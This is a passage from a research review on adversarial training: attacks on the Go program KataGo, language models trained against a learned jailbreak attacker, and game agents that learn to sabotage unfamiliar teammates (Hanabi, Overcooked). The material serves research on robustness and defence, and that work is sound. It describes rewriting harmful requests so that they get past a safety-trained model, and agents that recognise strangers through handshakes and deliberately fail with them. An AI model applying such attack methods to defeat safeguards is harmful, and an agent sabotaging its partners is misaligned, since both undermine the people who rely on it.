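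They also found a flaw unrelated to rings. A new adversary set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to take one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position blocked the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, after 6% as much training as KataGo.

KataGo's developer added positions from the ring and gift attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 version, the new ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Another round of training then produced an adversary that used a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of its games.

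Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from an undefended KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary with a moderate amount of search. It also didn't forget how to beat the earlier adversaries, because the training data still contained games from every previous round, though the researchers had not planned this.

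The ninth victim still lost to new attacks. An adversary trained in one more round won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Two others, which had never played the earlier victims, won 81% and 91% at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The defence had also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original, undefended version won 66% of games against the ninth victim when both used the same amount of search.

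KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Its developer suspected that the network judges whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program played at roughly the level of top human players. The original ring adversary, with no extra training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause of the flaw, or at least not the only one.

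The table compares the strongest results. "Known attack" means one that the defence had trained on, except in the transformer's case.

| Defence | Known attack wins | Newly trained attack wins | Same new attack, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, Dec 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds | low single digits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% |
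| Transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | – | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to attack. None of the new attacks matched the original adversary's 97% win rate, and some stopped working when KataGo searched more. All the attacks that still worked at high search used rings. They differed mainly in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, and a person who knows how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop them all. KataGo seems to have learned to handle each kind of ring separately. Keeping past opponents in training prevents the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors, but it does not ensure that the victim will recognise a new variation.

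The attacker also needs less computing than the defender, although stopping a known attack takes little. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as many. A developer who wants to find the next attack before anyone else must do most of that computing, whereas an outsider needs only one attack that works. Training the final round's adversary took 26% as much computing as the victim's entire training, including its original self-play, and the two separately trained adversaries took 5% and 9%.

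Tseng and colleagues think training on far more attacks might still work if finding them took less compute. They also suggest PSRO, since playing mostly against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore rings. They mention one concurrent defence, ResTNet (2024), which combines a convolutional network with a transformer. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but remained vulnerable.

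### Language models trained against a learned attacker

Safety training for language models has a similar problem. It typically uses a fixed set of harmful requests, and a model that has learned to refuse those may still comply with new ones. Several recent methods replace the fixed set with an attacker that learns alongside the model.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A separate classifier judges the exchange, and the attacker wins if the defender either helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

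The researchers prove that in an idealised version of this game, a defender at equilibrium gives a safe answer to every request. The defender can always guarantee a score of at least 0 by refusing, and if any request led to a lower score, the attacker would switch to it. The proof is sound but guarantees little in practice, because training does not reach an exact equilibrium, as the researchers accept, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the answer as safe.

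Other methods use separate models for the attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains them jointly, while *MAGIC* (2026) freezes each in turn while training the other, as in the Go experiments. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) finds that even a model without safety restrictions has to learn a particular defender's weaknesses to attack it well.

Liu and colleagues tested five small open models. For the largest, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the success rate on one set of disguised harmful requests fell from 74% to 37%. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced it only to 51%. Automated attacks that adapt to the finished model also succeeded less often. One method's success rate fell from 22% to 11%, while the rate for a method that works over several turns of conversation fell only from 76% to 66%. None of these methods trains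 a new attacker at length against the frozen defender, which is the test that the Go defences failed.

Training the attacker and defender together also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, much as the first KataGo adversary kept using the passing trick. When the defender was learning too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But this depended on letting the model reason privately before each move, and without that step the attacks were the least varied of all.

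The training could make the models less useful. On a test of general instruction-following, judges preferred the Qwen model's answers to those of GPT-4o 37% of the time before training and 21% after. The learned attacker was probably not the cause, since training on fixed attacks also lowered the figure, to 23%. Liu and colleagues restored it to 38% by also training the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary requests. This gave up some of the added safety, as the success rate on the disguised requests fell only to 37%, compared with 27% without the extra training. Even with this addition, the preference rate for Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, fell from 25% to 21%.

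## Why an adversarial teammate sabotages

In a cooperative game, an adversary can lower its partner's score only by lowering its own. Lauffer and colleagues show the consequences with a small example. The victim picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Adversary: C | Adversary: D | Adversary: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim: A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim: B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

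A with C and B with D are rival conventions. E costs both players a point whatever the victim does.

Suppose the victim plays A with probability p. Its average score is p against C, 1 − p against D and −1 against E. Neither p nor 1 − p can be negative, so an adversary that minimizes the victim's score plays E against every victim. The victim then scores −1 whether it plays A, B or any mix of the two, so changing its policy doesn't help.

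### The same score for every victim

A victim that always plays A has a real flaw, because it scores 0 with any partner who has settled on D. An adversary that played D would expose this, but training favours E because it lowers the victim's score further, to −1. A victim that mixes A and B evenly is more robust, since it averages 0.5 with either kind of partner, but it also scores −1 against E. The attack therefore gives the same result for a robust victim as for a brittle one.

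By the zero-sum standard for proving a flaw, a score of −1 shows nothing here, since even best play guarantees no more than that.

Lauffer and colleagues found the same problem in STORM, a game where two agents collect red and green coins on a grid. When the agents meet, they can compare a random coin from each collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. The researchers trained seven victims by different methods, in a version where agents cannot see their partner's position. By the end of training, the victims' average scores ranged from 0 to 0.98. They then trained an unrestricted adversary against each victim, and every victim scored 0 because the adversary learned not to collect any coins.

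In Overcooked, Lauffer and colleagues trained an adversary against a self-play cook in the cramped kitchen. The adversary blocked the plate dispenser, and the team scored nothing. We can check whether such a result reveals a flaw in the victim by putting another player in its place. Amateurs can beat the Go adversary, so KataGo must be making mistakes that it could avoid. But no cook can serve soup without a dish, so the zero score in Overcooked doesn't reveal a flaw in the self-play cook.

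### Nothing for the victim to learn

An attack that reveals nothing might still be useful as training, but this one is not. Suppose the adversary plays C, D and E with probabilities c, d and e. The victim's average score is

p × c + (1 − p) × d − e

Increasing p changes this score by c − d times the increase. Early in training, the adversary might play C 40% of the time and D 20%, so the victim gains by playing A more often. As the adversary learns to play E, c and d both shrink towards 0, so c − d does too. Once the adversary always plays E, the victim's choices no longer affect its reward, so a learning algorithm has no signal to learn from.

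In STORM, training against an unrestricted adversary left the victim worse off than training by self-play alone. The victim averaged 0 at the end of training, and it also scored 0 against two later attacks that did not allow the adversary to sabotage. A victim trained only by self-play averaged 0.96 against one of those attacks.

Suppose the victim could also work alone, using a third row in the first game that gave both players 0.3 whatever the adversary did. An unrestricted adversary would still play E against A or B, so the victim would learn to work alone every time. Its guaranteed score would rise from −1 to 0.3, but it would miss the score of 1 it could earn with a willing partner. Working alone is sensible if the agent often meets saboteurs, but bad if its teammates are merely unfamiliar.

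Using regret as the objective removes the reason to play E, but still lets an adversary cooperate with one partner and sabotage another. In PAIRED, an existing regret method, the adversary's reward is the score a second learner gets with it minus the score the victim gets with it. Lauffer and colleagues report that the victim they trained this way in STORM averaged only 0.13 by the end of training, and they attribute this to sabotage.

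### Spoiling the game for strangers

Sabotage also affects the search for varied strategies, even though no agent in that search has the job of attacking a victim. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, give a basic objective for training a new team alongside others:

self-play score − λ × (highest cross-play score with any other team)

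The weight λ sets how strongly training rewards a low cross-play score. A team can keep that score low without finding a new convention by recognising a stranger, perhaps through an early signal called a handshake, and then playing badly on purpose.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, observed agents doing this. For each of four existing Hanabi bots, they trained three new agents to be incompatible with it. The new agents played about three quarters of their games with copies of themselves for the usual rewards. In the rest, they played with the existing bot, and rewards that would normally be positive were negative. The partner stayed the same for a whole game, so an agent had time to infer which kind of game it was in.

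The new agents averaged nearly 24 points out of 25 with themselves and almost exactly 0 with the bot they had trained against. Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that the available information already showed to be unplayable. The averages for the four bots ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 such plays a game, compared with about 0.06 for an ordinary agent playing with itself. Each such play loses the team one of its three lives. Overall, the new agents were responsible for 2.67 of the three lost lives per game.

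The count probably understates the sabotage. The lowest figure came from agents playing with a bot that prefers colour hints, which often don't prove that a card is unplayable. Those agents played cards they had no hints about, which is terrible play, but this measure doesn't count it as sabotage.

The agents also sabotaged games with bots they had not trained against, playing an average of 1.57 known unplayable cards per game. They seem to have learned to recognise themselves and to sabotage most other partners. But two of the four agents in the published score table averaged about 10 points with one of the other bots, so they did not sabotage every game with an unfamiliar partner.

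Incompatible conventions alone would not have lowered the scores this far. Cui and colleagues also trained agents that could not tell which partner they had, and these scored between about 2 and 9 points with the bots they were meant to differ from. When an objective rewards low cross-play scores, a 0 earns more than a 2, so agents that can recognise an unfamiliar partner still gain from sabotage after they have found a different convention. The saboteurs were trained with a simplified version of LIPO, a published method, so the exact figures may not apply to LIPO itself.

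A team does not always need to recognise its partner in order to sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues give an example in which the players each make a single move at the same time:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D | Second player: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **First player: B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one team plays A with C and another plays B with E. Each team scores 1 in self-play, and the mixed pairs score 0. If the first team replaces C with D, its self-play score falls to 0.9. A with E still scores 0, but B with D scores −1, so the cross-play average falls to −0.5. With a λ of 0.25, the first team's objective rises from 1 to 0.9 − 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1.025. Training therefore rewards the switch, even though D scores less than C with both A and B.

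### Sabotage and self-interest

A low score cannot define sabotage, since a clash of conventions can also produce a 0. Lauffer and colleagues define *self-sabotage* as irrational behaviour that results from a training objective and causes an agent to act "against its own incentive in the underlying game", which is the game with the original rewards. An adversary that plays E does what its training rewards, but it is irrational in the underlying game because it would earn more there from C or D.

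Their test of rationality requires an action to be a best response to at least one possible partner. E fails because, against any victim, either C or D does better than E. D passes because it is the best response to B. By this test, an adversary that plays D against a victim committed to A is not sabotaging, even though the pair scores 0.

This definition is more general than a count of unplayable cards, which works only in Hanabi. Cui and colleagues say they have no general way to identify sabotage. But the definition also covers some partners who are not especially harmful. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' games, the adversary can play E and earn both players 1 whatever the victim does. C earns 0.9 if the victim plays A and 0 if it plays B, and D does the reverse. C and D are never best responses, so they count as irrational. An unrestricted adversary switches between them to avoid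 matching the victim. However, a beginner who had not noticed E might also play C by mistake, and the victim could then learn to play A and earn 0.9.

The definition gives a clearer answer in *mixed-motive games*, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. One example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. Each cell gives the victim's reward first:

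| | Adversary: Swerve | Adversary: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim: Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Victim: Straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An adversary that wants to minimize the victim's reward always goes straight. This lowers the victim's reward from 0 to −1 if the victim swerves, and from +1 to −10 if the victim also goes straight. The victim learns to swerve, and the adversary then earns +1, its best result in the game. This harms the victim but is not self-sabotage, because going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves. Lauffer and colleagues found that training led to this outcome whether or not they required the adversary to be rational.

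However, if the victim goes straight with probability q, the adversary averages 1 − 11q by going straight and −q by swerving, so going straight is in its interest only when q is below 10%. Early in training, when the victim may go straight half the time, an adversary that goes straight gives up a lot of its own reward to hurt the victim. Lauffer and colleagues' test still counts this as rational, because it only requires the policy to be a best response to some possible partner, not necessarily the actual one.

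The trained victim has learned to swerve, which is the safest policy because it guarantees at least −1. But it also swerves against a driver who always swerves, earning 0 when it could have earned 1. Even a rational, informative opponent can therefore make a victim too cautious for the people it will meet.

Sabotage can also occur when the players' interests conflict. Lauffer and colleagues describe another mixed-motive game in which the players prefer different conventions and the adversary has a move that gives both players −1. An unrestricted adversary plays that move, although any other move would earn it more.

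Researchers have several ways to respond to the problem:

- They can hide the partner's identity during training, so that an agent cannot cooperate with its own team and sabotage strangers.
- They can require the adversary to be rational, which rules out E in the first game but still allows C and D.
- They can require it to be competent, meaning that some partner must be able to reach a set score with it.
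- They can keep it close to human play, so that the victim practises with difficulties that people might plausibly cause.
- They can drop the adversary and train the agent on a wide range of partners or tasks instead.
- They can accept that some teammates really are saboteurs, and train the agent to limit the damage.

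## Seeking incompatible teams and hiding the partner's identity

One way to get varied partners is to train teams that fail when their members are mixed. Researchers who do this consider two strategies meaningfully different if each works with its own partner but they do badly together, so they search for teams with high self-play scores and low cross-play scores. They know that this also rewards sabotage. An agent that sabotages every game ruins its own self-play score, so it needs to know when it is playing with a stranger. The researchers therefore propose making it impossible for the agent to tell strangers from its usual partner.

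### Incompatibility as a measure of variety

Another approach rewards a new agent for choosing different actions from existing agents or following different paths. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that trivial changes can earn this reward. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot count as different, even if they could swap teams without either team making fewer soups. Cui and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that wiggles a finger at some point instead of learning a new way to walk.

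*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) introduces LIPO, which compares scores instead and trains several teams at once. Each team maximizes its self-play score minus λ times its highest cross-play score with any other team. A simplified form of this objective produced the Hanabi saboteurs. Only the highest cross-play score counts, so a team that copies one other team can't make up for it by being incompatible with the rest.

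LIPO relies on a proof that incompatible policies cannot be similar. For example, suppose a substitute replaces a player who makes ten moves in a team game, and at each move the substitute's choice differs from the original player's at most 1% of the time. The game then goes as before at least 90% of the time. If scores run from 0 to 10, the average can fall by at most 1 point, so a larger fall proves that the substitute's choices differ more often than that. It does not prove that the difference is useful, because an agent that stops working when it is paired with an unfamiliar partner also plays differently.

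In several games with more than one goal, LIPO consistently found more solutions than the methods it was compared with. Charakorn and colleagues also tested it in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Its teams behaved differently from each other, and training with them made other agents more robust.

The game Blind Bandits shows what the cross-play term adds. Two players each choose Left or Right three times without seeing the other's choices. One solution requires only two of the six choices to be right, so random players find it a quarter of the time. The other requires all six, so random players find it once in 64 games on average. Self-play typically learns the easy solution. When Sarkar and colleagues trained two teams with a method that rewards different actions, both almost always learned the easy solution, because they could still differ in the other four choices. The researchers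 then subtracted each new team's cross-play score with the first team from its score with itself. A second team using the easy solution would score equally well in both cases, leaving a difference of zero. With this change, the second team consistently learned the hard solution.

They also give a reason why this objective should help with unknown partners. Suppose each future partner plays with whichever convention in a set suits it best. Adding a new convention N to the set raises the average score by at least

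p(N) × [U(N, N) − highest cross-play score of N with the existing set]

where p(N) is the chance that a future partner follows N. If the set contains a single convention and 20% of partners follow another, which scores 10 with itself and 1 with the first, adding it gains 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points. Training ignores p(N), because nobody knows it. For a team that recognises itself by a private signal and sabotages everyone else, the bracket is large but p(N) is close to zero, so adding the team gains almost nothing.

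### A separate partner for each teammate

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) presents BRDiv, which trains K teammates for the ego agent to practise with and, for each teammate, a separate partner meant to be its best response. If one partner suits two teammates equally well, BRDiv treats the difference between those teammates as superficial, because the ego agent would learn the same thing from both.

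Let C(i, j) be the score of teammate i with the partner trained for teammate j. The objective adds up several terms, which simplify to

(2K − 1) × (sum of C(i, i)) − 2 × (sum of C(i, j) over all i ≠ j)

LIPO penalises a team only for its most compatible rival, whereas BRDiv penalises every mixed pair.

Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv on a five-by-five grid where two agents earn 1 for meeting in either of two opposite corners and 0.75 for meeting in either of the others. BRDiv produced teammates for all four corners, whereas a method that rewarded different behaviour could produce several that went to the same one. In a foraging game with three objects that the agents must collect together, BRDiv's teammates collected them in different orders. When paired with most of the unfamiliar teammates in both games, ego agents trained with BRDiv's teammates did better than those trained by the rival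 methods. BRDiv's measure of variety also correlated strongly with the ego agent's score (0.77 and 0.80). But variety is unusually easy to define in these games because they have only four corners and six orders.

BRDiv did worse in a cooking game, where many of the test teammates could do only part of the job. Its objective rewards high scores on the diagonal, so its training teammates are all competent, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that such teammates prepare an agent poorly for weak ones. BRDiv also does nothing to stop an agent from working out who its partner is.

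### How a handshake works

Sarkar and colleagues describe a handshake in Overcooked. A cook first puts a plate in an odd place. Its usual partner has learned to pick the plate up, but an unfamiliar partner keeps fetching onions. If the plate is still there a moment later, the first cook sabotages the game. The two teams may otherwise make soup in exactly the same way, but they count as different under the objective because their cross-play score is low.

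The handshake barely reduces the team's reward in self-play. Moving a plate takes a few steps, and the sabotage never happens because the partner always picks the plate up. Ordinary self-play training therefore doesn't determine what the agent does when its partner leaves the plate. Agents could even exchange signals on their first move and start sabotaging on their second.

### Redrawing the partner at every move

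Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, prevents handshakes in Hanabi. It builds on *off-belief learning*, an earlier method for stopping agents from developing private codes.

Suppose an agent happens to hint red more often when its partner's first card is playable. In self-play, the partner learns to play its first card after a red hint, which encourages the first agent to give the hint in those situations, and a convention forms. Off-belief learning breaks this loop by dealing the partner, on its turn, an imaginary hand that fits everything it has seen, on the assumption that all earlier moves were random. A red hint then reveals only which cards are red. The first card is often unplayable in the imaginary hand, so the partner does not learn to play it after a red hint alone. If the hints prove that the card is playable, it is playable in every imaginary hand, and the partner learns to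 play it.

An agent trained this way uses only the literal content of hints. A second agent can then train on the assumption that the first one made the earlier moves, a third on the assumption that the second did, and so on. Each agent can infer a little more from a hint than the one before it.

ADVERSITY starts from an existing bot and trains a new agent to be incompatible with it. Each move in training works as follows:

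1. **Choose a move.** The new agent looks at the history of the real game and picks its move.
2. **Draw a partner.** With probability λ the algorithm picks the existing bot, and otherwise a copy of the new agent.
3. **Reinterpret the past.** The algorithm deals the new agent an imaginary hand that fits the history. If it drew the bot, it assumes that the bot made every earlier move. If it drew a copy, it assumes that the agent from the level below made them, or a random player at the lowest level.
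4. **Play on in the imaginary game.** The new agent's move takes effect and the partner replies. The agent learns from the rewards for these two moves, with the sign reversed if the partner was the bot.
5. **Return to the real game.** The agent's move takes effect there too, and the next player repeats the process.

The agent chooses its move before the draw, and any history can lead to either partner. It therefore cannot use a handshake, or anything else it has seen, to predict which way the next rewards will count.

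Cui and colleagues trained seven levels. They set λ to 0.25 at the first and lowered it by 0.08 at each level until it reached zero, so the last three levels had no reason to score badly with anyone. They remained incompatible with the bot, where they did, because they had inherited their conventions from the levels below. The researchers trained three agents against each of four bots. One bot prefers rank hints, one prefers colour hints, one imitates people and one comes from off-belief learning:

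| Existing bot | Average self-play score of new agents | Each new agent's score with the bot | Average score between the three new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank hints | 24.2 | 2.2, 1.6, 2.1 | 24.1 |
| Colour hints | 24.0 | 3.5, 4.3, 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Imitates people | 23.9 | 4.9, 10.6, 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 1.7, 20.0, 5.5 | 8.3 |

The new agents almost never sabotaged games. With the bots, they played between 0.05 and 0.10 cards per game that they knew were unplayable, about as many as an ordinary agent plays with itself. They were responsible for an average of 1.42 of the three lost lives, about half, as expected if two cooperating players misunderstood each other.

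The agents trained against the rank-hint bot are the best evidence that the method finds real conventions. They learned to use colour hints to point out playable cards, and scored about 20 with the colour-hint bot, which they had never played with. Agents that sabotaged games with every unfamiliar partner could not have done this. The bottom row is less convincing because one of its three agents scored 20 with the bot it was supposed to differ from. In that run, ADVERSITY mostly failed to find a different convention.

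The main limitation Cui and colleagues give is that the method takes a lot of computation, which makes it hard to produce many agents. The method also requires a game in which players take turns, see each other's moves and have some information hidden from them. Sarkar and colleagues point out that in Overcooked both cooks see the whole kitchen. If a plate has been lying untouched in an odd place, there is no hidden information to redraw that would make this look like a normal game with the usual partner.

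### Mixed play

Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi, makes such situations part of self-play. It trains teams one after another and freezes each when it is finished. The first learns by ordinary self-play, and every later team maximizes

self-play score − α × (highest cross-play score with an earlier team) + β × (mixed-play score)

A game of mixed play has two phases:

1. **Blend.** The algorithm picks a random moment to switch. Until then, it chooses at random at every step, separately for each seat, whether the new team's policy or the earlier team's policy acts. It discards the rewards from this phase.
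2. **Self-play.** From the switch onwards, the new team's policy controls both seats and earns the normal rewards. Training treats the situation at the switch as if it were the start of a game.

A cook that finds its plate untouched may now be in a game with a stranger, where soups lower its reward, or in the second phase of mixed play, where they raise it. If β is large enough compared with α, the cook does better to keep cooking.

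The researchers tested different values of β in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions and have two turns, in each of which both must move one or two positions. They earn a point whenever they land together, for a maximum of 2, and the game ends with a penalty if either steps off the line. Stepping off is never sensible, so it is a clear sign of sabotage. These are the results for the second team:

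| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play score | Cross-play score with first team | Cross-play games with a player stepping off | Perfect cross-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Even a small amount of mixed play stopped the players from stepping off. With too much, the second team began to copy the first. The best value, 0.5, also gave the best score with a hand-written player that prefers to move left, a partner the first team had handled badly.

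Mixed play assumes that repeating a handshake lowers the players' reward. If the players can send each other meaningless signals without losing reward, they can repeat the handshake at every step and learn at once when self-play has resumed. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such signals from the game or penalizing them.

### Trials with people

To test CoMeDi with people, the researchers trained eight conventions and then a single ego agent, which practised with itself while learning to imitate all eight. They recruited 25 people online, who played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents in each of two Overcooked kitchens. In the kitchen where the cooks move around a ring, the average numbers of dishes were:

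| Ego agent | With people | With itself |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 5.36 |
| Same method without mixed play | 2.48 | 3.06 |
| Trained for different actions | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| Self-play only | 2.08 | 3.47 |

CoMeDi clearly beat the other three agents, though by a smaller margin in the cramped kitchen. In the ring, it also slightly beat an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25. That comparison is weaker because the expert played in person with eight different people and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

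The first two agents in the table differ only in mixed play, so the trial shows that mixed play helped, but not that it helped by preventing sabotage. CoMeDi's agent was also much better when playing with itself, so it may just have been better at the game overall. Mixed play also starts self-play from many situations that ordinary self-play never reaches. If unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures in Overcooked, as *OvercookedV2* argues, practice in them would help even if no agent ever sabotaged another.

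Sarkar and colleagues examined which of the eight conventions people followed in 5,000 situations, and could link just under half of the situations to a convention. Half of those matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and 20 of the 25 people followed it more than any other. Three people mostly followed the eighth and two the third. The additional conventions were therefore useful for some people, but four of the eight matched at most 4% of these situations.

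The ego agent has no memory, so it cannot stick to a convention it has just established. One person complained that it sometimes broke the flow of the game. In the cramped kitchen, it sometimes held an onion and waited for the human to fetch a plate, and kept waiting if the human didn't.

### Teams from a learned world model

LIPO and CoMeDi need more games to train each new team as the set of teams grows, because the new team has to play with all the earlier ones throughout its training. Loo and colleagues reduce the number of real games needed with a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen next in a game, so that agents can practise on its predictions. They first train the model alongside an ordinary self-play team. Each later team then plays a modest number of real games, with itself and with earlier teams, and the model generates further play from situations in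 those games.

The model can start simulated self-play from any situation recorded in cross-play, so mixed play is no longer necessary. CoMeDi, by contrast, gets only one starting point from each game of mixed play.

With the world model, the amount of real play grows in proportion to the number of teams, whereas with LIPO and CoMeDi it grows faster. Judging by the training settings for the cramped kitchen, LIPO uses 6 million steps of self-play for each new team and apparently another 6 million with each earlier team, or 216 million for eight teams. With the world model, the first team takes 20 million steps and each later one 2 million, or 34 million for eight. In the kitchen where the world model needs the most real play, out of the five tested, the total is 108 million, about half of LIPO's. These figures leave out the simulated play, so the method is most attractive where real play is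 slow or expensive.

Loo and colleagues measured sabotage in a simple game where two particles must meet at one of four landmarks. The game ends early if either particle leaves the area. They trained eight teams with each method, using the game's exact equations instead of a learned model. On average, 59% of cross-play games ended early for LIPO, compared with 9% for CoMeDi and 1% for their own method. CoMeDi's failures all came from its last two teams, which may have had no new convention left to find, since there were eight teams and four landmarks. Loo and colleagues also gave mixed play half the weight of cross-play here, while Sarkar and colleagues recommend giving it twice the weight, so the test probably understates what CoMeDi can do.

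They then compared the methods in Overcooked. The figures are average dishes over the five original kitchens, and the last row gives the score of an ego agent trained with each set of teams when it played with new teams from all three methods:

| | LIPO | CoMeDi | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.95 | 9.35 | 12.36 |
| Cross-play | 1.32 | 2.80 | 0.42 |
| Ego agent with new teams | 5.66 | 5.11 | 5.80 |

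The world model's teams have the largest gap between self-play and cross-play, which Loo and colleagues take as evidence of variety. But sabotage would also widen the gap, and they did not measure sabotage in Overcooked. LIPO also has a larger gap than CoMeDi, but its agents sabotaged far more in the game with landmarks.

More surprisingly, LIPO's ego agent did slightly better than CoMeDi's. When 40 people played with the three ego agents, the scores were similar. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier trial, where the team served about a third fewer dishes without mixed play. The way the ego agents learned may explain the difference. Sarkar and colleagues' agent imitated its training teams, so it could pick up their handshakes and odd habits. The agent in the later trial had a memory and learned by playing with the teams, so it could ignore habits that didn't help. If that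 is right, hiding the partner's identity matters less for an ego agent that learns from its own rewards.

### Sabotage with nothing to observe

Hiding the partner's identity only prevents sabotage that depends on knowing it. The players in Lauffer and colleagues' one-move game observe nothing, yet the team that plays A with C can still be rewarded for replacing C with D. A scores 1, 0.9 and 0 against C, D and E, and B scores 0, −1 and 1. If the other team plays B with E, the switch lowers total self-play by 0.1 and total cross-play by 1, so an objective that subtracts w times total cross-play from total self-play rewards the switch whenever w is above 0.1.

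For two teams, BRDiv multiplies total self-play by 3 and total cross-play by 2, which is equivalent to a w of about 0.67, far above the threshold. Sarkar and colleagues advise that mixed play is unnecessary in games where players can't see each other's actions, because handshakes are impossible there. But training can still reward sabotage in this game. Adding mixed play would not help much, since with only one move it can only repeat the self-play score. With the weights Sarkar and colleagues generally recommend, α = 0.5 and β = 1, the switch loses the team 0.2 and gains it 0.25 if cross-play is the average of the two seatings.

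D does little harm as a training partner if the ego agent can tell which partner it has, because the agent's best reply to D is A, just as it is to C. If the agent can't tell, and meets C and E equally often, A and B both average 0.5. With D in place of C, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0, so the agent learns to play A every time and scores 0 with every partner who plays E.

ADVERSITY's training schedule suggests a better reply. The method doesn't apply to a game with simultaneous moves, but a designer could copy the way it lowers λ to zero. The first stage would push the teams towards different conventions. In the last stage, low cross-play scores would no longer be rewarded, so the team playing A with D would gain 0.1 by going back to C, and the two teams would still be incompatible.

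### Teammates the search can miss

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, object that a set of teams can score well on these objectives and still leave out teammates that the ego agent needs. They define a *minimum coverage set* as the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible teammate. An ego agent that has learned all of these policies has a good response to any teammate, so they argue for choosing training teammates that teach it those policies.

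In the game with four corners, an objective like LIPO's can leave some corners unused. Suppose two teams already meet in the corners worth 1, and a third is learning. If it goes to a corner worth 0.75, it earns 0.75 in self-play and nothing in cross-play. If it copies an existing team, it earns 1 in both, for a total of 1 − λ. Copying therefore scores higher whenever λ is below 0.25, and the ego agent never practises with a teammate who prefers a corner worth 0.75. A designer can raise λ to prevent this, but in the one-move game that makes sabotage more rewarding.

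Rahman, Cui and Stone replace the fixed weight with a constraint. Their method, L-BRDiv, maximizes self-play scores while requiring that every matched pair score higher than any mixed pair that includes one of its members, by at least a set margin. The algorithm adjusts the weights on this requirement during training, raising them where a pair violates it and lowering them where a pair exceeds the margin.

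With a margin of 0.5, this would solve both problems. In the game with four corners, a copy breaks the condition, so the third team has to go somewhere new. In the one-move game, A with C already beats the mixed pairs by 1, so a lower cross-play score gains nothing and there is no reason to switch to D.

The constraint does not stop handshakes, though. A third team could go to a corner worth 1 but run away from any partner who fails its handshake. It would satisfy the constraint and earn more than a team that goes to a corner worth less, so the designer would still have to hide the partner's identity.

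## Requiring the adversary to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues would let an adversary do anything that is a best response to some possible partner. A designer gives agent i a goal, written Oᵢ, which may include lowering another agent's score. The agent then pursues that goal within one limit:

maximise Oᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ) over πᵢ, where πᵢ must belong to BR(π′) for some partner policy π′

They call this *rationality-preserving policy optimization*. The partner π′ can be any possible policy for that role, even if it is not the victim and the agent never encounters it.

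### The game without E

In the first sabotage game, the victim scores 1 if it plays A when the adversary plays C, or B when the adversary plays D. It scores 0 if it mismatches them, and both players lose a point whenever the adversary plays E. Requiring the adversary to be rational rules out E but allows any mix of C and D, because the two are equally good when the victim plays A half the time.

A victim who plays A with probability p now scores p against C and 1 − p against D. The adversary chooses whichever gives the victim the lower score. The victim does best by playing A and B equally often, which raises its guaranteed score from −1 to 0.5.

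The victim also has something to learn. Increasing p still changes its score by c − d times the increase, but c and d now add up to 1, so they cannot both shrink to 0. If the victim always plays A, the adversary plays D, and the victim gains by playing B more often.

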